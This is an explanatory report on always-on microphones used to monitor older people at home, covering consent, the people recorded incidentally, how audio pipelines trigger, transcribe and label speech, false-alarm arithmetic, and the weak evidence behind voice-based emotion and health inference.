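# Continuous Audio Monitoring in Homes for Care: Privacy, Consent and Data Retention

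## Listening devices for care at home, and the people they hear

Continuous audio monitoring for care means leaving microphones on day and night in the home of someone who needs looking after, so that software can detect sounds and words that may matter for that person's health or safety. Examples include a thud that may be a fall, a new cough, a cry for help or a muddled conversation about pills. The software sends an alert, often with a clip or transcript, to relatives or the company that supplies the care workers. Vendors aim these devices mainly at older adults who want to stay in their own homes.

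The older emergency pendant works only when its wearer presses it. A microphone works without anyone activating it, which is its main value to a person lying stunned on a bathroom floor. For the same reason, it also picks up the daughter on the phone in the kitchen, the visiting grandchild and the paid care worker without any action on their part.

In June 2026 *Architectural Digest*, in a series it runs with *Wired*, published Steven Blum's essay about a microphone from the company Sensi.AI (Sensi for short) in his father's Seattle home. Blum keeps watch on his father, who is 86, from 5,000 miles away, as Rowlands recounts in *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching* (2026). The family began to worry about a fall in 2024. Blum at first defended his father's wish to stay put, and a friend went further, saying that she would like "the right to fall down" when she was old. He also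 remembered the institution where his mother had spent a month, and he found studies linking a move into a nursing home with steeper cognitive decline. (People who are already declining are likelier to move, so the link alone does not show that the move does the harm.)

The microphone was the compromise, but it recorded far more than falls. Blum wrote that it picked up his father's "coughs, toilet flushes, and even snippets of private conversations". The Hustle's *How age tech is keeping grandma out of a nursing home* reports that relatives can also ask for transcripts, and gives the father's verdict as "pretty weird" but "worth it". That is one man's opinion, relayed by the son who installed the device. If the father thought the alternative was leaving his house, "worth it" shows only that he preferred the microphone to moving. Blum did seek his father's consent, but wondered whether a man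 of 86 could really understand what he was agreeing to.

### Three ways of listening

A microphone can always be on without always recording, and the devices now in homes differ in what triggers them to save sound.

Amazon's Alexa speakers are a familiar example of a wake-word device. The speaker checks sound for a set word, such as the product's name, and is supposed to start recording a command only when it detects that word. The person talking therefore decides when recording starts, unless the speaker mistakes another sound for the wake word. AARP, an American membership organisation for older people, has found that about half of adults over 50 either use a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa or are interested in one.

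Sensi's product is an event-triggered monitor, which listens all the time and saves audio when its software detects one of a chosen set of sounds, words or changes. Its small white pods plug into wall sockets. Home Instead, a home care company that offers Sensi to its clients, describes the process in *Meet Sensi, Your Virtual Care Companion*. The pods send "care-related audio" to Sensi's servers, where software filters it, analyses it and sorts it into data points. Staff see trends on a dashboard and get urgent notices by text message, email and phone.

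The same page has a long list of triggers. It includes audible falls, calls for help and sounds of pain, but also talk about medication, sleep, earlier falls and hospital visits, along with low mood and spoken thoughts of self-harm. Visits by ambulance crews and clinicians count as events, as do "positive interactions between caregiver and client" and tense ones in which the client resists care. Unlike the noise of a fall, talk about poor sleep is part of everyday conversation, so a monitor triggered by it keeps some of that conversation. The longer the list of triggers, the less an event-triggered monitor differs in practice from one that keeps everything.

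Devices that process speech continuously need no trigger. Their software interprets ordinary talk as it happens, to remember it and act on it unprompted. The most prominent candidate is a speaker from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's first hardware product would be a movable speaker without a screen, built as an AI companion for the home. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*, writes that it may use cameras, sensors and personal data to become more proactive, and that OpenAI plans to unveil it in 2026 and release it in 2027. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, reports that it would also have a battery and parts that move on their own.

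All of this came from a leak rather than an announcement, so we can only guess how much household speech the product will process. The general direction is clearer. Axios' *AI moves into family life* describes earlier home systems as mostly needing a command, and new ones as able to remember conversations, infer household patterns and adapt to each member of a family. A wake-word speaker would need little extra to remember what people say to it. Inferring household patterns requires more, because much of the useful evidence is in talk not addressed to the device. Companion devices for older people are already on the market. ElliQ, which The Hustle mentions, gives medication reminders, manages appointments and helps with crosswords.

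### Who buys, who gets the alerts, who is in earshot

The person who buys a smart speaker for the kitchen usually also sets it up, talks to it and receives its output. Monitoring for care splits these roles among several people, so fixed terms help to distinguish the roles.

The care recipient is the person whose safety or health the device is meant to monitor. The account holder is the person or agency that set the device up, accepted its terms and controls its settings. A registered speaker has given the device a voice sample so that it can recognise them. Everyone else within range is a non-registered occupant, whether they live in the home, work there or are visiting. Raw audio is the sound recording itself, such as a clip of a fall. Derived data is whatever software computes from raw audio, including transcripts, emotion labels, alerts, trained models and dashboard entries, such as one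 showing that a client is sleeping worse this month.

In Blum's family the son installed the device and the father received the care, but Sensi markets its product mainly to home care agencies. On its main page, the company asks readers to imagine a 70-year-old called Alice "under your care", where "you" means an agency. It presents the product as "The Standard of Care for Agencies", promises tools for managing several locations, and runs a "Growth Hub" of ideas for winning business. The software captures clips and transcripts and sends the agency alerts with recommended actions for the client's family, so relatives may learn of an event from the agency. Another version of Sensi's page lists payers (in American health care, the insurers and public programmes that cover the bills) among those the product can serve.

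Sensi takes a different tone when advertising to households, asking "Why Compromise on Independence?" and offering testimonials about a urinary infection, a medication error and a fall. Both pitches may be sincere, but an agency that buys the service has interests that the family does not share, whether or not it passes the cost on to them. The agency employs or places the care workers whose voices the pods pick up, so it can use the service to manage its staff as well as to keep its client safe. Sensi offers it "insights on caregiver-client dynamics" for rewarding workers and pairing them with clients.

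It is hard to say how many homes this arrangement reaches. Sensi claims to support more than 80% of major American home care networks, but doesn't define "major" or "support". A network can have a contract with Sensi and still have pods in only a small share of its clients' homes.

The non-registered occupants are easier to count, at least roughly, because surveys of family care show who tends to be around. Among Americans who care for someone aged 50 or older, 74% live with that person or within 20 minutes of them, AARP reports. Blum, an ocean away, is unusual. The typical relative who might receive an alert is also someone the microphone records on most days. Children are often nearby too. Nearly one in three family caregivers is raising a child under 18 while looking after an adult, according to AARP's *New Report Reveals Crisis Point for America's 63 million Family Caregivers* (2025).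 Daniel Zhang, of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, told Axios that the unit of impact "is often the family, not the individual users".

### The case for monitoring

The argument for these devices starts with falls that nobody sees. Schlosser (2026), in *Startup uses motion sensors and AI to tell families*, reports that Michael Nassirian, a former Microsoft executive, founded a monitoring company after his mother-in-law hurt herself in a fall and told no one. A flyer from Sensi (2026) quotes a daughter who believes her mother would have spent hours on the ground without Sensi. It also quotes a relative of a man whose alert watch had never sent the family an alert. A device that requires nothing of the person who has fallen has an advantage over one they must wear, charge or press.

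Testimonials that a vendor has picked can show that its product found some falls, but not how many it missed or how often it raised a false alarm. Sensi's phrase "the highest level of precision" means little without a measurement. Detecting falls also doesn't require recording what people say. Nassirian's system uses motion sensors, and the Vayyar Care unit, which Kiplinger's *AI Apps and Tools for Older Adults at Home* describes, uses radar to detect a fall or a person who has lain too long on the floor. A microphone can also pick up the things on Home Instead's list that a person has to put into words.

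Three-quarters of Americans over 50 want to stay in their homes, and 47% doubt that their community will go on meeting their needs, according to AARP's *Applied AgeTech in Real Life* (2026). The first figure does not measure demand for monitoring. AARP's *The Desire and the Reality of Aging in Place* (2026) draws on 90-minute interviews with 16 adults over 50. Some wanted cameras, or devices that could alert someone if something went wrong. One man said that his fall device made him and his family feel safer, though it has a button for him to push. AARP nonetheless concluded that bringing a monitor into the home "is not a neutral act", because some people take it as a sign that others no longer trust them to manage.

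The case for home monitoring also rests on money and labour. A nursing home in the United States costs about $10,000 a month on average, The Hustle notes, and care workers are in short supply. Families fill much of the gap. AARP counted 63 million Americans who gave ongoing care to an adult, or to a child with a complex condition or disability, in the year before its 2025 survey, 20 million more than a decade earlier. Nearly a quarter of these caregivers put in 40 hours a week or more. Worldwide, people aged 65 and over may make up one in six of the population by 2050, according to a projection cited in Congdon's *Can Intelligent Monitoring Help Older Adults Live Safely at Home Longer?* (2026), which reports on a Canadian system meant to stretch health care capacity.

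Comparing the device's price with that of a nursing home makes the device look like better value than it is, however, because nursing home staff can lift a resident off the floor and the device can only send a message. Home Instead sells Sensi as an addition to hours of in-person care, so a fair comparison with a nursing home would include those hours and the relatives' unpaid work as well as the device. An alert to a family member is also useful only if that person knows how to respond, as AARP's interview study points out.

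Nearly one in four carers of people over 50 look after someone with a memory problem or a form of dementia. George Demiris, who leads a federally funded centre on AI and ageing, told Scientific American's *How AI-powered ‘smart homes’ could transform care for people with dementia* that he sees "a lot of potential" in technology that supports the independence of people in cognitive decline. These people may benefit most from an unprompted alert, but they are also the least likely to remember that the pod in the hallway is listening.

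More families are using monitoring, but estimates of how many vary. *Caregiving in the US 2025*, a survey of 6,858 caregivers by AARP and the National Alliance for Caregiving, found that use of remote monitoring had risen from 13% in 2020 to 25% in 2025. The 2025 figure was 30% among younger caregivers and 22% among those over 50. Home Instead helped fund the survey, which does not by itself discredit the number. A December 2025 poll for NORC's *Spotlight on Health* found that only 12% of unpaid caregivers used health and safety monitoring and that 64% were not considering it.

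Much of that gap probably comes from different definitions. The 25% figure includes apps, wearable devices and video platforms, while NORC asked about remote tracking, fall detection and health devices. In AARP's 2026 report, among people over 50 who have provided care, 26% use location detectors, 12% use motion sensors, and 12% use remote patient monitoring that shares readings with health professionals. These surveys describe a public that is getting used to monitoring, mostly through trackers. None has a separate category for microphones that listen all day, so they give no estimate of how many homes have a device like Blum's.

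### When a remark leaves the room

People who object to such a device often say that it invades privacy, and people who defend it reply that the care recipient has already told the agency far more intimate things. Both can be right, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, which she calls contextual integrity, explains how. In her view, information always moves within a social setting, such as a friendship, a clinic or a workplace, and each setting has norms about who may pass what to whom, and on what terms. Privacy is breached when information moves in a way that breaks the norms under which someone shared it, not whenever a person loses secrecy or control. To find a breach, one asks who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what condition it is passed on (in confidence, say, or by legal duty).

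Suppose a care recipient tells a visiting friend that she has stopped taking her evening pill because it makes her groggy. Talk about medication is on Home Instead's list of triggers, so the pod may save the remark and the agency may receive a clip. The clip contains the same information about the same person, but it goes to a company's staff instead of a friend, and it is reported automatically instead of being left to the friend's discretion. If she had told a nurse, she would have expected the remark to go into her notes. By Nissenbaum's test, sending the clip to the agency breaks the norms of the visit, even though the agency already has a list of every pill she takes.

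Nissenbaum allows, however, that a new flow of information can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. A missed pill can be dangerous, so an agency responsible for the woman's medication has a decent argument for knowing about it. The argument fails if the friend replies that she has stopped taking her own pills too, because she is only visiting and isn't a client whose health the agency is responsible for.

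## How a device turns household sound into recordings and alerts

A remark about an evening pill passes through a series of programs, which engineers call a pipeline, before an agency can read it. One program selects sounds to save. Others detect speech, identify the speaker and transcribe the words, and another writes the message. Mistakes at one stage carry over into the next, and even if a late stage detects no problem, it cannot undo a recording that an earlier stage has already made and sent.

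Companies that sell monitors rarely publish their pipelines in detail. *Affordable Audio Hardware and Artificial Intelligence Can Transform the Dementia Care Pipeline* (Potamitis, 2025) describes one stage by stage for the home of a Greek couple with dementia, a woman of 87 and a man of 90. They are Potamitis's parents, according to the October 2025 version of the paper, which later appeared in the journal *Algorithms*. Two care workers cover the day in eight-hour shifts, and relatives visit. Potamitis presents the work as a case study of two people and claims only that the engineering is feasible. Sensi's pipeline may differ at any stage, but it has to perform many of the same tasks.

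### Why a triggered recorder has to listen all the time

In the Greek system, a microphone and a small processor, which together cost about €20, sit on a bedside table. The processor receives 16,000 sound measurements a second and computes the loudness of each block of 1,024, which lasts about a sixteenth of a second. When a sound triggers the device, it records 15 seconds of audio, compresses the recording and sends it over the home Wi-Fi to a server.

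The device must run the loudness check even when the room is quiet, because it has no other way to detect silence. Even a device that "records only when triggered" must therefore monitor sound continuously.

Sensi's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the product as "triggered only upon detecting anomalies", and Sensi tells families that it "works round the clock". *Sensi.AI raises $31M Series B to redefine aging-in-place*, a page from the investor Entrée Capital, says that the pods generally go in the bedroom, the bathroom and the living or kitchen area, and that the company's AI "continuously collects the audio".

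These claims could all be true if the trigger controls only the alerts and the analysis never stops. Sensi's own answers suggest this, because the system first learns a baseline for each home, which requires analysing ordinary days, and the promise about anomalies concerns when it sends alerts. Where the constant analysis happens matters more for privacy. Most household talk never leaves the house if the pod does the analysis, but all of it leaves if a server does, and the trigger then determines only what a person gets to see. Home Instead says the pods send "care-related audio", which suggests some selection before sending, but it also says the filtering happens on Sensi's servers.

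A triggered device may also save sound from before the trigger. Software can recognise a thud only after receiving part of it, so a recording that began at the trigger would miss the start. Designers can solve this with a rolling buffer, which is memory that holds the last few seconds of sound and overwrites the oldest part as new sound arrives. When the trigger comes, the device adds the buffer's contents to the start of the clip. Suppose a woman tells her husband not to mention something to their son, and four seconds later drops a cup. With a ten-second buffer, the clip of the cup includes her words, which the device would otherwise have overwritten within ten seconds.

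The Greek device also has such a buffer, but uses it to pass sound between the two halves of its processor. According to the October version, a trigger starts a recording of the next 15 seconds. Anything people said before the trigger is therefore not recorded, though the recording may miss the beginning of the sound that mattered. The device has no memory card and room for only one recording, so clips do not accumulate on it. Sensi's FAQ gives no buffer length and doesn't mention sound from before a trigger.

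A loudness trigger may miss a person who slides quietly from a chair to the floor, but it will record a slammed drawer. In the Greek home it can produce several hundred recordings a day. On one day that Potamitis charts, the system, which is promoted mainly for detecting falls and coughs, logged 177 events, about 68% of them speech.

### Sorting speech from coughs and thuds

Voice activity detection software finds speech in a recording. It estimates how likely it is that someone is talking in each brief slice of sound, then outputs a yes or a no. It doesn't identify words. It counts a television newsreader's voice as speech and may miss a faint voice from the next room.

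A voice detector that runs before anything leaves the device can hold speech back or pick it out for sending. Potamitis mentions a cheaper set-up in which a spare phone uses a voice detector to choose the clips it sends. In the system on the bedside table, the detector marks where a voice or a burst of coughing begins and ends in clips that already exist, so it doesn't keep any conversation off the server.

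The server also turns each clip into a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis and pitch on the other. A neural network called the Audio Spectrogram Transformer then scores the picture against 527 kinds of sound, including coughing, groaning, thuds, breaking glass, smoke alarms and whispering. It was trained on AudioSet, Google's collection of more than two million ten-second excerpts from YouTube. Potamitis uses categories such as thuds, bangs and crashes as stand-ins for falls, and software later in the process has to work out whether a person was involved.

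The output is a log entry with the time, the loudness and the three most likely labels. One printed example scores a clip 0.37 for a cough, 0.21 for silence and 0.15 for throat clearing. Anyone who later sees only the word "cough" will not know how low its score was. A log entry takes up far less space than a recording, and it can leave the home even when the audio stays there.

Potamitis tested this stage on 100 clips that contained a cough, a sneeze or throat clearing and 400 that contained none of them, including speech, television, door slams and silence. A clip counted as a detection if any of those three labels was among the network's top three. The network classified all 500 clips correctly, which is a good result, but the test covered only one house and used a generous rule that treats a sneeze and a cough as the same thing. A detection also does not identify who coughed, so a care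 worker's cough could be added to the couple's health record.

Fall detection had no such test. The system recognised one real fall at night from sound alone, which shows that detection is possible but not how many falls the system would miss. Better evidence is hard to collect. Nicolaou (2024), in *Acoustic Sensing for Assistive Living*, points out that labelling recordings from a real home with what happened is often impractical and sometimes impossible. Missed falls are especially hard to count because the device may have saved nothing to check. Conditions in a home are also worse than in a laboratory. Household noise makes both speech recognition and sound-based alerts less reliable, according to Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*.

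### Who spoke, and what they said

When a clip contains speech, the next step is diarization, which splits it into stretches by speaker. The resulting timeline might show one voice from the start to the fourth second and another from the fourth to the ninth. The software that Potamitis used examines overlapping windows of about five seconds, converts each stretch of speech into a voiceprint and groups the stretches whose voiceprints are alike. Diarization alone does not identify the speakers.

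The Greek system also labels speakers by name, using 20 recordings of 15 seconds from each of six people: the couple, two care workers and two relatives. Without names, the system could log a care worker's question ("Do you want to go home?") as a patient's delusion about where she lives.

On 100 test clips, the system identified exactly the right set of speakers in 66. It most often missed the two people it was meant to look after, failing to detect the woman in 40% of the clips in which she spoke and the man in 23%. For the care workers and relatives, the miss rate ranged from 0% to 11%, though each of them spoke in fewer than 20 clips. In addition, about one in five of the clips that the system attributed to one of the care workers did not contain that person's voice. Such errors do little harm in a research project, but an agency that used similar labels to manage its staff could wrongly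 conclude that a worker took part in an argument.

Speech recognition, which turns sound into text, did much worse. Potamitis tried Whisper large-v3, a free model from OpenAI, and found a word error rate above 90% for the couple. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the speaker said, and at 90% the transcript is useless. Old age alone did not explain the errors, since healthy Greek speakers from 60 to over 80 got good transcripts. Potamitis blames a combination of trembling or breathy voices, long pauses and repetitions, television noise, echoing rooms, a shortage of informal Greek in the training data, and clips that cut sentences in half.

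The same software would probably transcribe a healthy visitor far better than it transcribed the couple, so a device installed for someone with dementia may produce its most readable text from other people. Small errors are also dangerous, because a transcript can change "I didn't take it" to "I did take it" without anything in the text looking wrong.

The pipeline could not produce clean transcripts automatically, so Potamitis typed out 50 conversations by hand to test whether a language model could spot delusions. ChatGPT-5 received the text and a short family history. According to the October version of the paper, it flagged all ten conversations that contained delusional talk and none of the other 40. This is evidence of how the language model performs on clean transcripts of clear-cut cases, not of how the whole pipeline performs.

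### From a log to a message

In daily use, the language model writes a report for the carers from the log of sound labels and a description of the household. The reports came from ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's computers, so the log and the description had to leave the home. Potamitis stresses that the recordings can stay there, on a server in the home. The description in the October version includes the couple's first names, ages, diagnoses and mobility problems, and first names for the care workers.

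A language model can also make an uncertain log sound like a finding. One sample report counts 82 speech events, 37 coughs and 17 sneezes, and suggests a cold or a respiratory infection. It also treats the speech as a good sign because the couple are communicating, although the label does not distinguish a pleasant chat from an anxious question repeated all afternoon. Another report links a cluster of coughs to a chronic cough that the household already knew about. Potamitis had the model draw on a dementia care guide and cite its pages, which helps keep the advice sound but does not correct wrong labels in the log.

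Gaps in the log are another problem. In one report, the model could not confirm when the couple went to bed because the last entry was at 18:14. Such a gap might mean that they were asleep, the Wi-Fi had failed, or someone was unconscious.

The pipeline's most convincing success used speech labels and their times, without a transcript. Labels between midnight and seven in the morning showed that the couple were often up and talking after the care workers had left, which explained why they were exhausted during the day. A doctor adjusted their medication and the pattern stopped.

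Alerts are the last stage, and the paper mostly describes what the system could do at this point. If the microphone picked up a thud followed by silence or moaning, the model would flag a possible fall, and the server would email and text relatives and carers. Potamitis reports no measurements of how quickly these messages arrive or how many would be false alarms. Potamitis also plans to add a talking assistant that would calm or redirect the couple through a loudspeaker.

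### What a small error rate adds up to

The number of false recordings depends on how often a device makes a decision as well as on how often it is wrong. Take an imaginary monitor that decides once a second whether to save a 30-second clip. It makes 86,400 decisions a day. If it is wrong in just 0.01% of the seconds when nothing relevant is happening, it has

86,400 × 0.0001 = 8.64

false triggers a day, or about nine. They produce a little over four minutes of unintended recording daily, and about 26 hours in a year.

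Real errors would cluster at times when the television was on, and a second false trigger during a clip might add little or nothing to it, so the total would fall below 26 hours. The total would rise if the device made more decisions. The Greek device checks loudness about 1.35 million times a day, and a classifier that ran that often with the same error rate would have 135 false triggers a day.

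Relatives also cannot receive every trigger, because nine a day is more than 3,100 a year. If the care recipient falls once in that year and the monitor catches it, the real fall is one trigger among thousands. A further check by software or a person can spare the family nearly all of those messages. But the clips have already been saved by then, and if a person does the checking, a stranger listens to them. The designer could instead require stronger evidence before the device saves anything. Cutting the error rate tenfold would leave 2.6 hours of unintended recording a year, but the device would probably miss some real falls.

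Even a perfect score on a small test is weak evidence. In the cough test, the classifier made no false detections in 400 clips. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, its error rate could plausibly still be as high as three divided by 400, or 0.75%. At 300 clips a day, that rate would mean about two false cough detections daily. It would take about 30,000 clips without a mistake to support a rate as low as 0.01%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues propose counting false alarms per day in real use, which is a better measure for a family because it accounts for how many decisions the device makes.

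Smart speakers offer a rough comparison. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television programmes twice near popular speakers and looked for activations without the wake word. In the worst cases, they found 0.95 an hour. At that rate, nine hours of television would cause about as many false activations as the imaginary monitor has in a day. But most would be much shorter than 30 seconds. On some speakers, only a tenth lasted ten seconds or more.

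Those results are dated, since manufacturers have had six years to change their software. They also concern an easier task, because a speaker has to detect one short phrase, while a care monitor may have to detect dozens of sounds and topics. Complaints about false activation have continued with newer products. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* reports a proposed class action by a user who alleges that Meta's AI glasses recorded several of his conversations without the trigger words. Even if his allegation is true, it doesn't show how often the glasses record by mistake.

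### What Sensi's accuracy figure measures

Sensi answers the question "How accurate is the system?" with a figure of 85% to 90%, and says general models reach "barely 60%". Both figures are for audio sentiment analysis, which judges from a voice whether the speaker's mood is good or bad. Neither covers the detection of falls, coughs or talk about medication, but a reader could easily take the 85% to 90% as a score for the whole product because it appears under a question about the whole system.

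Even for sentiment, the figure is hard to interpret. Sensi does not describe the recordings it used, say who decided the correct labels, or report missed distress and false detections separately. The last omission matters because distress is presumably rare. If one clip in twenty contained distress, a program that labelled every clip "fine" would be 95% accurate but detect no distress. An error rate of 10% to 15% would also produce many mistakes in a talkative home. The Greek home had about 120 speech events on the day that Potamitis charted, so 12 to 18 of them would be labelled with the wrong mood.

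A sentiment score does not help identify falls. The software could mistake the thud of a remote control dropped on a wooden floor for a person falling, and send a daughter at work an urgent message about her father while he is watching television. Sensi does not give a rate for such false alarms in its FAQ.

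## Inferring emotion and health from a voice

Sensi's figure of 85% to 90% concerns speech emotion recognition, software that assigns an emotion or mood to a speaker from the sound or words of their speech. Older versions rely on acoustic features, which are measurements that an engineer chooses in advance, such as pitch, loudness and speaking rate. According to the guide for human raters used in *DementiaBank-Emotion* (Jeong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), sadness should sound low, quiet and slow, and fear should sound high, loud and fast.

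Newer systems mostly use learned representations, which are long lists of numbers that a large neural network computes from each slice of a recording. That network was trained for another job, such as transcription. A much smaller network then learns which patterns in the numbers go with which emotion. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built partly on Whisper, the program that failed to transcribe the Greek couple. The system averages the numbers over the whole clip, adds a second list computed from a transcript, and estimates how likely each emotion is.

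The output can be a category, such as "sad", or a position on a scale. The most popular scales are valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from sluggish to highly activated. Human listeners supply the training labels for both categories and scales. In MSP-Podcast, a large collection of podcast clips, the category is the emotion that most listeners chose, and the scale scores are averages of their seven-point ratings (*Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration*, 2026). Anger and fear are both unpleasant and highly activated (Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues, *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition*, 2026), so a daughter who saw only her father's valence and arousal scores could not tell whether he was angry or afraid.

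### Who decides what a clip expresses

Nobody can look up the correct emotion for a recording. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 collections of emotional speech and separated two kinds of label. An expressed label records the emotion the speaker meant to convey, which researchers know when they have asked an actor to sound angry, for example. A perceived label records the emotion listeners heard. Everyday speech usually has only perceived labels, because no one told the speaker what to convey.

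Listeners often disagree about which emotion a voice expresses. Feng and colleagues entered a 2025 contest that used MSP-Podcast, in which at least five people rated each clip. The raters did not settle on one emotion for 15,932 of the training clips, about 19%. The test excluded such clips, according to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025). The contest's scores therefore probably overstate how well the software would work in a home, where ambiguous remarks are not removed first.

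Researchers can instead record how listeners disagree. If one of five listeners hears a neutral voice, two hear anger and two hear sadness, Zhang and colleagues record the proportions as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A dashboard that displays a single word can't show this disagreement.

### From actors to ordinary conversation

Many of the speech collections that developers train on contain recordings of actors reading set sentences, often with exaggerated emotion. Zhang and colleagues trained an audio model on each of their collections and measured its macro-F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both misses and false detections and gives rare and common emotions equal weight. The average was 66.0 for acted speech and 40.1 for speech from sources such as podcasts and television. This is a large gap, although the comparison is rough because the collections differ in size and in their lists of emotions.

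Some published scores for acted speech are also too high because of how researchers ran the tests. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) tested seven published systems in two ways, first with the same actors in the training and test recordings, as many researchers do, and then only with actors the system had never encountered. Accuracy was between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points lower with new actors. The largest drop, from 88% to 25%, was on a collection with only four speakers, where guessing would give 14%. That system had apparently learned how those particular speakers sounded in each mood. Some methods cope much better, and one system built on learned representations fell only from 97% to 90% on another collection. A monitor in a new client's home has to work on unfamiliar voices from the first day.

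Even strong systems get modest results on natural speech. Feng and colleagues placed among the top three teams in their contest with a macro-F1 of about 41 on eight emotions. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026), a pilot study, reports that open-source models detected almost none of the sadness, fear, anger or surprise that researchers had heard in the conversations. The models still agreed with one another 90.8% of the time, so agreement between them was no reason to trust their results.

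Commercial audio models have similar weaknesses. *VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 280 clips of speakers reading scripts that would fit several emotions. The best, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose the correct emotion from seven options for 44.3% of clips, and the six models averaged 35.1%. They recognised fear in only 15% of the frightened clips and labelled almost half of those clips neutral. Newer models may do better, but these were clean recordings of American accents, with no television in the background.

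Sensi's figure is for sentiment, a coarser judgement than choosing among seven emotions. When Debaupte and colleagues reduced the choice to positive, neutral or negative, the best model scored 66.2%. Two-thirds of those clips were negative, so a program that called every clip negative would have scored slightly higher. These results make Sensi's statement that general models reach "barely 60%" believable. Sensi's own figure would put it far ahead of those models if its test was as hard.

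Sensi also says that its model identifies sentiment without relying on particular words, and so works in any language. That would help in a home where transcription fails, but ignoring the words may discard much of the evidence. In *From Generative to Discriminative* (2026), a model given only the text of a collection of television dialogue scored 47.3, while the best general speech model scored 43.3. On a collection recorded by actors, the order reversed, and text scored 54.2 while speech scored 76.7. How much the sound of a voice adds seems to depend heavily on the kind of conversation.

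### Older speakers and people with dementia

The training data includes few of the people care monitors are meant for. Only five of 92 speech emotion datasets included anyone aged 65 or over, according to a count cited in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025).

Fournier and colleagues tested whether emotion recognition models trained on one age group work on another. They recorded 52 young adults doing mental exercises with a virtual assistant and compared them with older adults who had done the same, some of whom had mild cognitive impairment (a measurable decline short of dementia). The models used sound, video and transcripts. Those trained on emotion labels from the older group did no better than chance on the younger one. For models trained on young adults and tested on older ones, which matters more for care, the evidence was too weak to tell whether they kept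 any useful accuracy. Models that predicted scales, such as how pleasant the situation was and how well the person was coping, transferred better in both directions. Models trained and tested on older adults outperformed those trained and tested on young ones, so old age was not in itself the obstacle.

Dementia makes even human labels less reliable. Jeong and colleagues collected ratings of 108 people, half of them with Alzheimer's disease, as they described a picture of a chaotic kitchen. They measured agreement between raters with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa for the Alzheimer's group was 0.09 before the raters met to discuss difficult cases and between 0.23 and 0.31 afterwards. Raters could not agree on a label for 137 of 752 utterances in this group, compared with 9 of 740 in the healthy group. Different panels rated the two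 groups, so the disease may not explain the whole difference.

Laughter was a particular problem because some speakers with Alzheimer's laughed to save face when they could not find a word, and software trained on healthy speakers could easily label that as joy. Jeong and colleagues explain why such errors are likely, but they did not run such software on the recordings to measure how common the errors are.

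### A feeling, or what listeners call a feeling

Appraisal theory, which Fournier and colleagues favour, gives some support to the idea of reading emotion from a voice. It holds that an emotion arises when a person judges what an event means for them, and that the voice and face carry traces of that judgement. If so, software could in principle use those traces to infer the state that caused them.

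Sceptics reply that the software never has access to the speaker's state. It learns from labels, and when listeners supply the labels, it can learn only what listeners would say. Jeong and colleagues found that, among speakers with Alzheimer's, clips labelled joyful were louder than clips labelled sad. But listeners had been told in the rating guide to expect joy to be loud and sadness quiet, so the result can't establish that happier speakers talked louder. Jeong and colleagues describe the labels as perceived emotion, and Debaupte and colleagues warn against claims to determine "a person's inner state or personal risk level from voice alone".

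The sceptics have the stronger argument on present evidence. The software could still be useful, since a good care worker also acts on the impression that a client sounds low. But the care worker can ask the client what is wrong, and dismiss that impression if the answer is a sore throat.

The developers' best reply is that they don't need to name a mood correctly if they can detect a change in it. Suppose a woman's naturally flat voice takes 20 points off her mood score every day. If her score falls from 50 to 35, the error doesn't affect the 15-point drop because it is the same on both days. Experienced human raters work in a similar way, and one in the Alzheimer's study reported listening for a change from each speaker's "typical pattern".

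This is a serious argument, but it depends on having the right baseline. Sensi's system learns one for each "environment", which may mean a home with several voices in it. A client who was already depressed when the pods were installed would have a depressed baseline, and a baseline that updates itself could absorb a slow decline. A cold or new dentures could also change a voice. Not every change in mood alters the voice, either. When healthy speakers in the Alzheimer's study sounded sad to the raters, their pitch dropped about three and a half semitones from their own neutral level, but the pitch of speakers with Alzheimer's barely changed. That comparison rests on only 20 sad utterances, but it suggests that a personal baseline may be less useful for people with Alzheimer's, who are among those who most need monitoring.

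### Loneliness, depression and cognitive decline

Some companies infer health from speech. JubileeTV, which lets families make video calls to an older relative's television, has added voice analysis from a company called Canary Speech. Wright, a JubileeTV executive, explains in *Your Parent Seems Fine* that relatives receive scores for wellness, mood, stress, energy and "cognitive patterns" after a call. The analysis covers only these calls, so it is much narrower than a pod that listens all day. It needs consent from both the older person and a family administrator, and the audio is deleted afterwards. Wright says that the analysis concerns how someone speaks and not what they say, but also that it covers "linguistic patterns", which normally means looking at the words.

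Kelly (2026), in *AI Listens In*, describes the aim as a baseline for each older person. Kelly also raises the concern that relatives may misread a falling cognitive score. Wright calls Canary's technology clinically validated but gives no error rates for the scores families receive.

Loneliness is the hardest of the three conditions to infer, because it is a feeling about one's relationships. A monitor could record that a man spoke to nobody on Tuesday, but he might have enjoyed the quiet. Lima, Capstick and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating spoken language as a biomarker for automated screening of cognitive impairment* that researchers have linked word choice to loneliness in older adults. A link across a group is far from enough to judge reliably whether one person in it is lonely.

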